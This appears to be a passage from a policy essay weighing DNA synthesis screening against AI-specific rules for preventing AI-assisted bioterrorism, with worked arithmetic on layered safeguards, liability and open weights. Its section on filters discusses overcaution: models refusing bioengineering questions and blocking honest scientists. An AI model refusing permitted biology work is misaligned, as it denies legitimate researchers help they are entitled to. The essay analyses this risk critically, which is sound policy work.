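The policy doesn't cover people who receive no federal money. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. An attacker working alone is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy protects against him mainly by encouraging suppliers to screen everybody. Many may do so because running two separate systems is a nuisance, but they are not required to.

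Biologists welcomed the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many synthesisers already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them.

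The requirements take effect in phases and won't all be in force until October 2027. NIST has a lot to do before then, and its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy isn't sure the money will come. A later administration could also revise the policy, because it rests on an executive order.

That last point is slightly awkward for the generalist, because NSTM-6 looks extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's three signs. It addresses a harm that nobody has yet caused with synthetic DNA, it restricts honest scientists, and the executive issued it without new legislation. Yet few people would call it oppressive, since it only requires those scientists to use a reputable supplier. The burden a rule places on people seems to matter more than how many of the three signs it shows.

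### The rest of the market

Two American bills would extend screening to customers without federal funding. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bipartisan *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, suppliers would face random adversarial tests and could lose their certification or pay civil penalties, while legitimate institutions would get faster reviews. The House bill was introduced on 31 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

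Both bills went to committee, and in mid-November NTI still listed reconciling them as a task for Congress. NTI hoped for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce the legislation. The House passed a narrower bill on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, but that bill supports technical standards and best practice and doesn't compel every supplier to screen.

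Other governments are at various stages:

| Place | Position, as Mehta and Hopkins describe it | Binding on private suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A law proposed in December 2025 would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids there, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue; they expect adoption in 2027 | Not yet |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 for suppliers and customers | No |
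| New Zealand | A bill with compulsory screening has stalled over its provisions on genetic modification | Not yet |
| China | No national policy on screening, though large suppliers such as BGI attest that they screen | No |

A strict American law would affect foreign suppliers too, because they would have to comply to sell to Americans. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans make 30 to 40 per cent of global purchases, and think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. This overstates the gap somewhat, since big companies that screen fill a large share of orders and others may screen without advertising it, but an attacker needs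 only one supplier that will sell to him.

For that reason, adding up coverage can overstate protection. Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent biological catastrophes, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent of suppliers screened with 90 per cent success, and people chose suppliers at random, the system would catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of dangerous orders. But an attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would order from them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants governments and companies to limit what they disclose, so that attackers can't easily identify those suppliers.

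### AI company heads ask Congress to act

On 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials called on American legislators to make screening mandatory, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the full text and signatures. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Kapoor also signed, and he and Amodei have rarely signed the same document.

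The signatories ask for checks on orders, customers and the machines that make DNA, and for records that investigators could use afterwards. They want Congress to act in its current session, and they suggest that states consider their own rules based on existing guidelines. They call the evidence about present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. They add that "support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI".

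Fortune (2026) noted that the AI executives were asking for protection against a threat their own technology had helped to create. Their signatures are weak evidence of how much screening would help, because a rule on DNA suppliers costs an AI company almost nothing. The heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, whose companies would have to comply, signed too. But they might also gain from the rules. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones, so the rules could entrench them.

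The letter does very little to resolve the disagreement between the two camps, because someone can sign it and also want rules on AI, as Amodei does.

### Limiting the damage after an attack

Screening can prevent an attack but can't limit the harm from one that gets through, so the generalist needs other defences for that. Righetti breaks the risk of bioterrorism into stages: the number of people with the resources and intent, their chances of technical and operational success, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people it kills. Screening and model safeguards both act mostly on technical success. Detection, vaccines, masks and clean air act on the last two stages, so they would help even if every earlier control had failed.

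**Detection.** The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, warns that public health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar germs in sewage or in samples from travellers, without waiting for a doctor to notice something unusual. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, an outbreak that has infected 64,000 people had infected only 1,000 a month earlier, when officials could still hope to trace most of the people involved.

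**Vaccines.** Britain began vaccinating the public against Covid-19 in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That was far faster than earlier vaccines. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But in the example above, infections would double twenty times in 100 days, enough for one infection to become a million if nothing slows the spread. Manufacturers would then have to produce the vaccine, and health workers would have to give it to people.

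A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne germs even if no one has identified them. Hospitals, power stations and food distributors could stock enough to stay open through the worst weeks of an outbreak. Respirators are cheap compared with a vaccine programme, but people need to have them when the outbreak starts and wear them properly.

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can reduce the number of live germs in indoor air. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air and respirators together prevented 70 per cent of those infections, each person would infect only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would shrink. Reaching 70 per cent would be hard, because people also infect each other at home and by touch, and officials would have to improve many buildings before the outbreak began.

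Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more resources into vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for a pandemic, whether natural or deliberate. Her case is strong, given how many people Covid-19 killed without any attacker. These measures also require no judgement about anyone's intentions, since an air filter, for example, works the same way whoever released the germ.

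Governments nevertheless keep underfunding these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation partly undermines their own programme, because resilience requires many agencies, legislators and private bodies to act together, and they admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. They think this is one reason restrictions on a few AI companies look tempting. The screening policy supports their view of the government, since it appeared fifteen months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it.

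Defences protect people only once they are in place, so the proper comparison is between the defences governments will probably have and those same defences with a rule on AI added. Those who favour general controls over AI-specific ones can fairly answer that Congress is no quicker at regulating AI. If it fails to pass a popular bill on DNA orders, it may well fail to pass a contested one on AI models.

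### Does biology favour the attacker?

Amodei supports nearly everything on the generalist's list. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he recommends early detection, air purification, better protective equipment and rapid vaccine development. But he expects limited results from them because he thinks attackers have the advantage in biology. A response takes so long to organise that he thinks much of the damage will usually be done before it takes effect, so prevention must be the main defence until better technology reduces that advantage.

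His argument shows a weakness in the comparison with computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan write that "the same analysis applies to biosecurity", but the history they describe depended on quick, cheap fixes. Biological fixes take far longer, and searching for dangerous viruses in order to prepare for them may itself be dangerous. The precedent therefore gives little reason to expect a quick recovery from a biological attack, although it is not evidence against controls on materials.

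How far biology favours the attacker, however, depends on the germ and on how defenders prepared in the years before. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, and antibiotics can save people who take them early enough. A released virus may fail to spread, and the attacker can't easily test it in advance. Defenders also have vastly more money and more scientists. Amodei's reasoning applies much better to vaccines, which come after an outbreak has begun, than to filters already running when it starts.

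Even if Amodei is right about the balance, his argument supports prevention in general. Screening DNA orders becomes more valuable for the same reason that safeguards on AI models do, so the argument doesn't by itself show that governments need both. Amodei says that screening complements those safeguards but can't replace them. He favours making screening compulsory, partly because it would reduce biological risks that have nothing to do with AI.

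### What experts expect from safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters for its memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how AI's abilities and various safeguards, including the two measures together, would change it.

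The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 per cent a year. According to the abstract of the full study of the same title, the estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. The newest models already appear to score about that well.

The median expert puts the risk at 1.25 per cent a year if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, according to the institute's page about the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate falls to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also take measures against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law requires DNA companies to screen orders and customers.

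On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline annual risk, and the two safeguards remove 0.85 points, or nearly nine-tenths of the increase. If the annual risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12 per cent without the safeguards and 4 per cent with them. The safeguards would also reduce expected deaths by at least 850 a year, and probably by many more, because only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people are counted.

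Experts can be badly wrong about this subject, as those who predicted the results of the Active Site trial were. The survey's premise, that half of non-experts could produce influenza, was also extreme. In the Active Site trial, only about 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks for making a harmless virus. The direction of the survey's estimates is probably more reliable than their size. Of the 46 experts surveyed, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so the sample wasn't made up only of biosecurity specialists without laboratory expertise.

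The combined estimate of 0.4 per cent can't show whether rules on AI are necessary, because it reflects the effect of both safeguards together. The generalist would be nearly right if screening accounted for most of that effect, but badly wrong if the restrictions on models did.

### Two imperfect layers

Simple arithmetic helps to separate the contributions. Suppose that screening stops 90 per cent of attempts and that model safeguards stop 80 per cent. These figures are invented, and the first is better than anything now in place. If the two kinds of failure are independent of each other, then

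share that passes both = (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

With both layers in place, 2 per cent of attempts get through, compared with 10 per cent with screening alone and 20 per cent with model safeguards alone. Adding model safeguards to screening therefore lowers the share by 8 percentage points, while adding screening to model safeguards lowers it by 18. With these numbers, a government that could have only one layer should choose screening.

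As screening improves, the AI layer has less left to do. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| Share that screening stops | Pass screening | Pass both layers | Additional attempts that model safeguards stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 99% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The model safeguards stop 80 per cent of whatever reaches them in every row, but their absolute benefit falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom one, so the percentage alone could make them look equally valuable throughout. The generalist's best quantitative argument is that a costly rule on AI would add very little protection if governments had excellent screening.

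Independence is a strong assumption, though. With 90 per cent screening, 100 attempts in 1,000 pass the screen, and 200 would beat the model safeguards. If all 100 are among those 200, then 10 per cent of attempts get through both layers, the same share as without safeguards on AI.

Some overlap of this kind is likely. An experienced virologist with a university post may be able to work without a chatbot's help, and he is also much more likely to convince a supplier that his order is legitimate. A beginner with no institution behind him is likely to fail at both. The real figure is therefore probably between 2 and 10 per cent, which means the AI layer removes fewer than 8 percentage points.

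The calculation also errs in the other direction, by treating every attempt as one that needs made-to-order DNA. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 attempts don't require an order that any supplier would screen. Screening stops 90 per cent of the other 800, so 280 attempts pass. If the failures are independent, model safeguards cut that to 56, which is 224 fewer. Even perfect screening would leave the 200, and model safeguards would stop 160 of them. Better screening therefore reduces the value of model safeguards, but not to zero, and the value that remains depends on how many attackers can do without a DNA company.

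The value of a small absolute benefit depends on how much harm an attack would do. Suppose there were one serious attempt every ten years, and any attempt that passed both layers would kill a million people. If screening stopped 90 per cent of attempts and the two layers failed independently, the AI layer would save an average of 8,000 lives a year. If screening stopped 99 per cent, the AI layer would still save 800. That could easily justify a cheap filter that rarely bothers honest users, but it would be a much weaker argument for a measure that delayed useful medicines or closed off a whole class of models.

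The United States doesn't yet have anything like 90 per cent screening for people outside federally funded research, and most other countries have no binding screening rule. Model safeguards are therefore most useful during the years when governments are still building up screening, provided that attackers can't just use a model without safeguards.

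## What are the strongest arguments for rules aimed at AI developers?

Safeguards on AI models can add some protection beyond what DNA screening provides, but that alone doesn't justify a law, since several companies already install safeguards by choice. People who want a law give five main reasons. Most are old arguments for regulating dangerous industries, and some fit AI better than others.

### One place to act against several threats

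Defences such as DNA screening and spam filters each work against one kind of attack, so a government that relies on them has to foresee each threat and build a separate defence for it. If attackers of every sort use the same few AI models, the companies that run those models could act against all of them.

Amodei focuses on biology because it worries him most, but he thinks that much of his reasoning also applies to cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology, and that a worse threat may yet emerge. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) points out that many AI rules apply to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. A terrorist using a general-purpose chatbot belongs to no regulated sector and is harder to find and regulate than a power company.

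However, this is only loosely a single control. A filter that recognises questions about pathogens won't recognise malicious code, and experts who can test for one danger usually can't test for the other. Defences against the different threats share a company, its customer accounts and its security staff, but not much else. Anderljung and colleagues also leave narrow models out of their proposals, even dangerous ones, because they think more targeted rules would suit those models better. A biological design tool might therefore need a separate regime.

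The claim about unforeseen threats fits badly with the rules its supporters propose. Anthropic wants outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In his June essay, Amodei writes that the government's power to block a model must be limited to those four and include protection against political favouritism. That limit is sensible, but officials could not use the power against a fifth threat until the law changed. Supporters can still defend a more modest claim, that a company already checking customers and conversations could probably extend those checks to a new danger faster than a government could build a defence from nothing.

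Kapoor and Narayanan see the concentration as a weakness. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they warn that if restrictions on models are the main defence, a single breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could cause instability. They are right that relying on one defence is risky, but a government can put duties on developers and keep its other defences.

A company that hosts an AI model is in roughly a bank's position, because it can see what its customers do. Governments make banks check customers and report suspicious payments, and that duty helps against drug trafficking, tax evasion and terrorism. A company that publishes open weights is more like a laptop maker, which never sees what its customers do. Nobody expects laptop makers to prevent cybercrime, even though nearly all of it relies on personal computers.

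### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Tort law lets people sue those who harm them. One of its guiding ideas, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi did much to develop, is that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

Suppose sparks from a steam railway burn the crops beside its track. The railway could fit a spark guard for £1,000, or each farmer could leave a strip of land bare at a cost of £200. With 100 farmers, the bare strips would cost £20,000, so the railway should fit the guard. With three farmers, the strips would cost only £600, so the farmers should leave them bare.

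AI looks like the case with 100 farmers, because a few companies train frontier models, while thousands of laboratories, suppliers and hospitals would have to act downstream. GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* lists safeguards against misuse and tests for dangerous capabilities among the precautions developers can take. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can do much less. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, developers use contracts to push responsibility onto these smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

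*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars that AI developers, rather than users or operators, are the least-cost avoiders, subject to various caveats, but it doesn't argue the point. The evidence for this view is thinner than its popularity suggests. A proper test would compare what developers and downstream parties would each have to spend to prevent the same attack. The DNA company may well be the cheaper party if the attack needs made-to-order DNA, but if it doesn't, there may be no supplier to regulate.

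Even the best-known critics of AI-specific rules use the least-cost avoider principle. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, cite it when they suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. They think an account that has made hundreds of requests is much easier to judge than each request as it arrives. Investigators can also look back at an account after an attack. The duty to monitor and report would fall on companies because they host AI models, so it is an AI-specific rule, though a light one.

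Account monitoring should work best against beginners, because a novice who relied on a chatbot for as long as the Active Site trial lasted would leave a much longer record than an expert who asked two good questions.

### Should developers pay for an attacker's crime?

A government can put responsibility on the least-cost avoider by setting rules in advance or requiring compensation afterwards. Negligence law makes a company pay if it was careless, while strict liability makes it pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

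The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, is based on the same comparison. It would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophes, including any event that kills at least 100 people or destroys at least $1 billion of property. Strict liability lets a company choose its own precautions. It also directly addresses what a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI regards as the core problem, which is that people other than the developer bear the risk of an AI system helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

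Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on AI companies burden toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools. The comparison with dynamite partly supports them, because strict liability for blasting falls on whoever sets off the explosion, not on the dynamite's manufacturer. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to hold a fertiliser maker liable for the Oklahoma City bombing, because the bombers' crime came between the sale and the deaths.

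Toolmakers are sometimes liable for misuse under tort law, though. Manufacturers have a duty to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, but a developer may not be liable if an attacker deliberately gets around robust and reasonable safeguards. That seems fair, and it would reward companies for good safeguards. It also fits AI better than fertiliser, since a company that hosts a model is still providing a service while the customer misuses it. American developers already face some risk of liability. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, tort liability applies to software by default, although most attempts to write a general software liability law in the United States have failed.

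A bigger problem with liability is that a company can't pay for a very large disaster. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only a sixteenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it about 6 per cent of the incentive it should have to prevent such a disaster. The article proposes that frontier companies jointly cover whatever one of them can't pay, which would also encourage them to watch each other. But five such companies together could still pay less than a third. A government that wants developers to take precautions against the worst attacks therefore has to require those precautions in advance.

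### What a model can't see

A safeguard has few drawbacks only if it doesn't get in the way of honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor think biology raises the same problem as phishing emails, which a model can't distinguish from honest marketing. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. They write that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering work to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist.

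That burden could be heavy. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everyone else would stop nine attackers and block about 10,000 honest users. If the filter covered only a narrow set of topics that all ten attackers need but just 10,000 honest people ask about, it would still stop nine attackers but block about 100 honest users.

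The case for a filter therefore depends on whether attackers need help with something that few other people ask about. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of trade-off elsewhere. They first listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their argument, then accepted a reader's correction that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because users lose much less than they would if all emails were blocked. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, similarly concludes in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

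Developers can also get information that the model lacks. A DNA company checks the customer when an order looks suspicious, and an AI company could do the same for the 100 biologists its filter has blocked. But scientists without a well-known employer would find it harder to pass these checks, and everyone would give up some privacy. Kapoor and Narayanan warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that giving a model extensive personal information about its users creates new security risks. They add that defenders need capable models too, for example to improve the screening of dangerous DNA sequences.

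If regulators punished companies for every dangerous answer but never for a needless refusal, companies would have a strong incentive to refuse too much, which could seriously harm legitimate biology. The Belfer Center warns that overreaching rules could slow biomedical innovation, which would weaken national security. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to measure how often they block honest scientists as well as how often they stop dangerous requests.

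### Safeguards that cost one company and protect everyone else

Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run some of its models with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. Amodei says that for some models they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running the model for users. Only some competitors have classifiers, and he notes that nothing requires any company to keep them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its safeguards although all would be better off if everyone kept them.

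Suppose two companies each spend $100 million a year on inference, and a classifier accounts for $5 million of that. An attack involving either company's model would hurt both, because customers would leave and governments would impose harsh rules. Suppose, then, that each classifier saves each company $3 million a year in expected losses and saves the public $30 million. Only the 5 per cent comes from Amodei. Compared with having no classifiers at all, the yearly gains and losses in millions of dollars would be:

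| Choice | Company A | Company B | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep classifiers | +1 | +1 | +60 |
| Only A keeps one | −2 | +3 | +30 |
| Only B keeps one | +3 | −2 | +30 |
| Neither keeps one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are each $2 million better off without a classifier, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop their classifiers, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if both had kept them. The public loses $60 million. A law could solve this by setting an expected penalty of just over $2 million for dropping a classifier. If inspectors caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $20 million.

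The two companies in this example would welcome such a law, because it would let each keep its classifier without losing out to the other. But if an attack did the companies no damage, the $3 million savings would disappear. Each would then prefer that neither used a classifier, and no voluntary agreement would last. A law is therefore most necessary when an attack would do little damage to the companies themselves.

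The table also assumes that each classifier protects people independently of the other. If attackers could easily switch to the unprotected model, a single classifier would achieve very little, and one careless company could waste everybody else's money. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly predicts that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will determine how quickly people adopt AI.

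Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight Institute essay that self-driving car companies with better safety records have done better commercially. Waymo leads the field, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise shut down. But they partly credit regulators, who took away Cruise's licence. They also contrast cars with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a particular product and companies have arguably neglected safety. Misuse of AI may be more like social media, because investigators might never learn which chatbot, if any, a dead attacker had used.

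Kapoor and Narayanan accept the general argument, describing races to the bottom on safety as "extremely common" and giving steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation as examples. They say the race ends once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. The argument isn't specific to AI, since DNA suppliers that screen their orders have the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to deal with such races sector by sector, which works well for cars and aircraft, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to one sector.

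### Developers are the first to know

Drug companies see the results of their own trials before anyone else, so regulators make them hand over the data. Anderljung and colleagues made an early and influential version of this argument for AI. They describe an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can appear without anyone planning or noticing them. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve quite suddenly, and nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might be able to do.

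Models can also gain abilities after their release, whereas a drug does not become stronger after its approval. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. A customer can also train a model further on specialised data or connect it to other software.

Some researchers think the sudden jumps in ability are partly an illusion created by all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps. If a model's accuracy on each step rises gradually from 70 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) to about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). This is a good objection to the idea that abilities appear from nowhere, and regulators might get earlier warning by testing each step. But the danger can still rise suddenly, because an attacker also needs to get every step right.

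Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers assess risks before release, let outside experts examine their models, use the results to decide how to release them, and continue monitoring them afterwards. They expect that voluntary efforts won't be enough and want regulators to have the power to obtain information.

The case for outside testing rests on developers' incentives as well as on expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that developers that build the best possible test of whether their models can help hackers may have to admit that they are knowingly releasing a dangerous product, so it is "much better for them to not find out in the first place". The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of lawsuits makes this worse by discouraging developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He therefore considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse.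 One remedy, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend, is to give some legal protection to companies that submit to independent audits and rigorous testing.

Tests can still mislead. The uplift studies showed how differently people perform at a keyboard and at a laboratory bench, so a regulator could easily approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating tests as a simple pass or fail, because they expect a thorough test always to find some way to misuse a model. They would rather use testing as an early warning for defenders. Their later essay for the Knight Institute lists transparency and auditing among the measures that both camps support. Of the five arguments, this one has the widest support.

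### When the industry helps to write the rules

Developers' knowledge is a reason to regulate them, but it also gives them influence over the regulations. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research lab of the AI company Cohere, though it states that authorship doesn't imply an employer's endorsement. Anthropic wrote its own legislative proposal, and Amodei promises substantial money to support it.

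Leading companies could gain even from rules that cost them money. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20 per cent. Rules can also favour the testing methods and safeguards that leading companies already have.

The usual answer is to exempt small developers. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This limits the problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers settled on that number rather arbitrarily. A fixed threshold may also exempt dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Private auditing raises a similar difficulty. Amodei would let private organisations do the testing under government inspection, and the Belfer Center proposes a market of licensed auditors. But if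 developers can choose and pay their auditors, lenient auditors may get more work.

Legislators should give little weight to a company's support for rules that would burden its rivals more than itself. Self-interest doesn't prove that a rule is bad, though. The heads of two DNA companies supported compulsory screening, which they might profit from, and screening is still a good idea. Legislators should also ask who paid for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence on language models and biosecurity had come from groups with a small number of effective altruist funders.

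Without rules, however, the companies that might capture a regulator would decide for themselves what to test and publish. The risk of capture is therefore a stronger argument for independent regulators than for having no regulators.

### A release that nobody can take back

If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the developer can't do either to the copies other people have downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues add that running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a powerful model than could build one. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model's weights, and within a week people had posted them online without permission.

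This permanence makes it worth waiting for information. Suppose that publishing a safe model benefits society by 100 units and publishing a dangerous one costs it *H* units. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. A delay for testing would cost 10 units and would reveal half of the dangerous models, which the developer would then not publish. The expected values are:

- publish now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × *H* = 95 − 0.05*H*
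- test first: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.5 × *H* − 10 = 85 − 0.025*H*
- never publish: 0

Testing first is better than publishing immediately if *H* is more than 400, which is four times the benefit of a safe model. Never publishing is better than testing first only if *H* is more than 3,400. The fact that nobody can undo a release is therefore a much better argument for delay than for a ban.

Anderljung and colleagues call openness an important public good because open models lower costs and help academics hold developers to account. They compare a temporary restriction on openness to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it.

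The marginal risk of publishing a model also depends on what attackers can already download. If an equally capable model is available, publishing another does little harm, even though it is permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor helped develop a method for assessing marginal risk. Using it, they and their collaborators found that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The answer for biology will change as models improve, and what a delay can achieve depends greatly on how soon others publish comparable models.

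Encryption software, bomb recipes and scientific papers have raised the same problem. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of bird flu research, but a few months later it supported publishing revised versions. AI differs in that a published model, unlike a paper, can keep answering a beginner's questions.

### Which arguments need a large uplift?

How much AI helps novices in the laboratory is still unclear, and the arguments differ in how well they would survive if the answer turned out to be very little. From the least dependent on a large uplift to the most, they rank as follows:

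1. **Outsiders need tests and disclosure.** This argument is strongest when nobody knows how large the uplift is, because testing is how people find out. A long run of reassuring results would weaken it.

2. **Competition erodes safeguards.** A cheap safeguard needs to prevent very little harm to be worth keeping. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so safeguards that cost the whole industry $1 billion a year would have to prevent about 77 deaths a year on average. Even if Righetti's figure of about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year were a hundred times too high, safeguards that prevented two-thirds of the remaining 120 would still be worth the money, leaving aside the cost to honest users.

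3. **One upstream control covers several threats.** No single threat has to show a large uplift if the total is large. But the clearest gains so far are in cyberattacks, which rarely kill many people, so as an argument about mass-casualty misuse it still leans heavily on biology or on threats that nobody has identified.

4. **Developers are the least-cost avoiders.** A developer can prevent only the harm that its model adds. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *u*, then AI accounts for 1 − 1/*u* of successful attacks among those who use it. With an uplift of 1.4, even perfect safeguards would prevent only 29 per cent of those successes, while controls on materials could act on all of them. Liability depends even more on uplift. American civil courts generally ask whether it is more likely than not that the defendant caused the harm, and on these averages AI passes that test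 only if *u* is above 2. Records of what an attacker asked could settle a particular case, but a victim would first have to obtain them.

5. **Nobody can take back published weights.** A short delay for testing needs only a modest chance of serious harm. A lasting restriction would sacrifice the benefits of open models for everyone, so it needs good evidence that a particular model would help attackers much more than the models they can already download.

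## Do rules on AI still help once capable models become widely available?

A safeguard on one company's model does little good if an attacker can download an equally capable one. Open-weight models have so far kept catching up with the best hosted ones, so controlling a model usually provides only temporary protection. The value of that protection depends on how long it lasts and what governments do in the meantime.

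### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes two policy targets. A frontier target is whatever the best models are at the time. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The best model costs more to train every year, so only a few companies can build one and a government can keep track of those companies. But once somebody reaches a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly.

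Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of getting more out of the same computing budget. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everybody gets better performance for their money. The company with the largest budget therefore reaches a new ability first, and has moved further ahead by the time smaller developers get there.

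Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, an ability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $100 million after two years and $1 million after six. Most people would never pay even that, because they could download a model someone else had trained.

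A weapon such as a virus doesn't become harder to make as the best AI models improve, so an attacker who needs a certain amount of help can use any model that provides it, however old. Toner has heard the reply that defenders will always have better models than attackers, and she thinks this advantage will help to some extent in some cases. It seems more promising in computer security than in biology, where a better model might design a vaccine sooner but factories would still have to make it.

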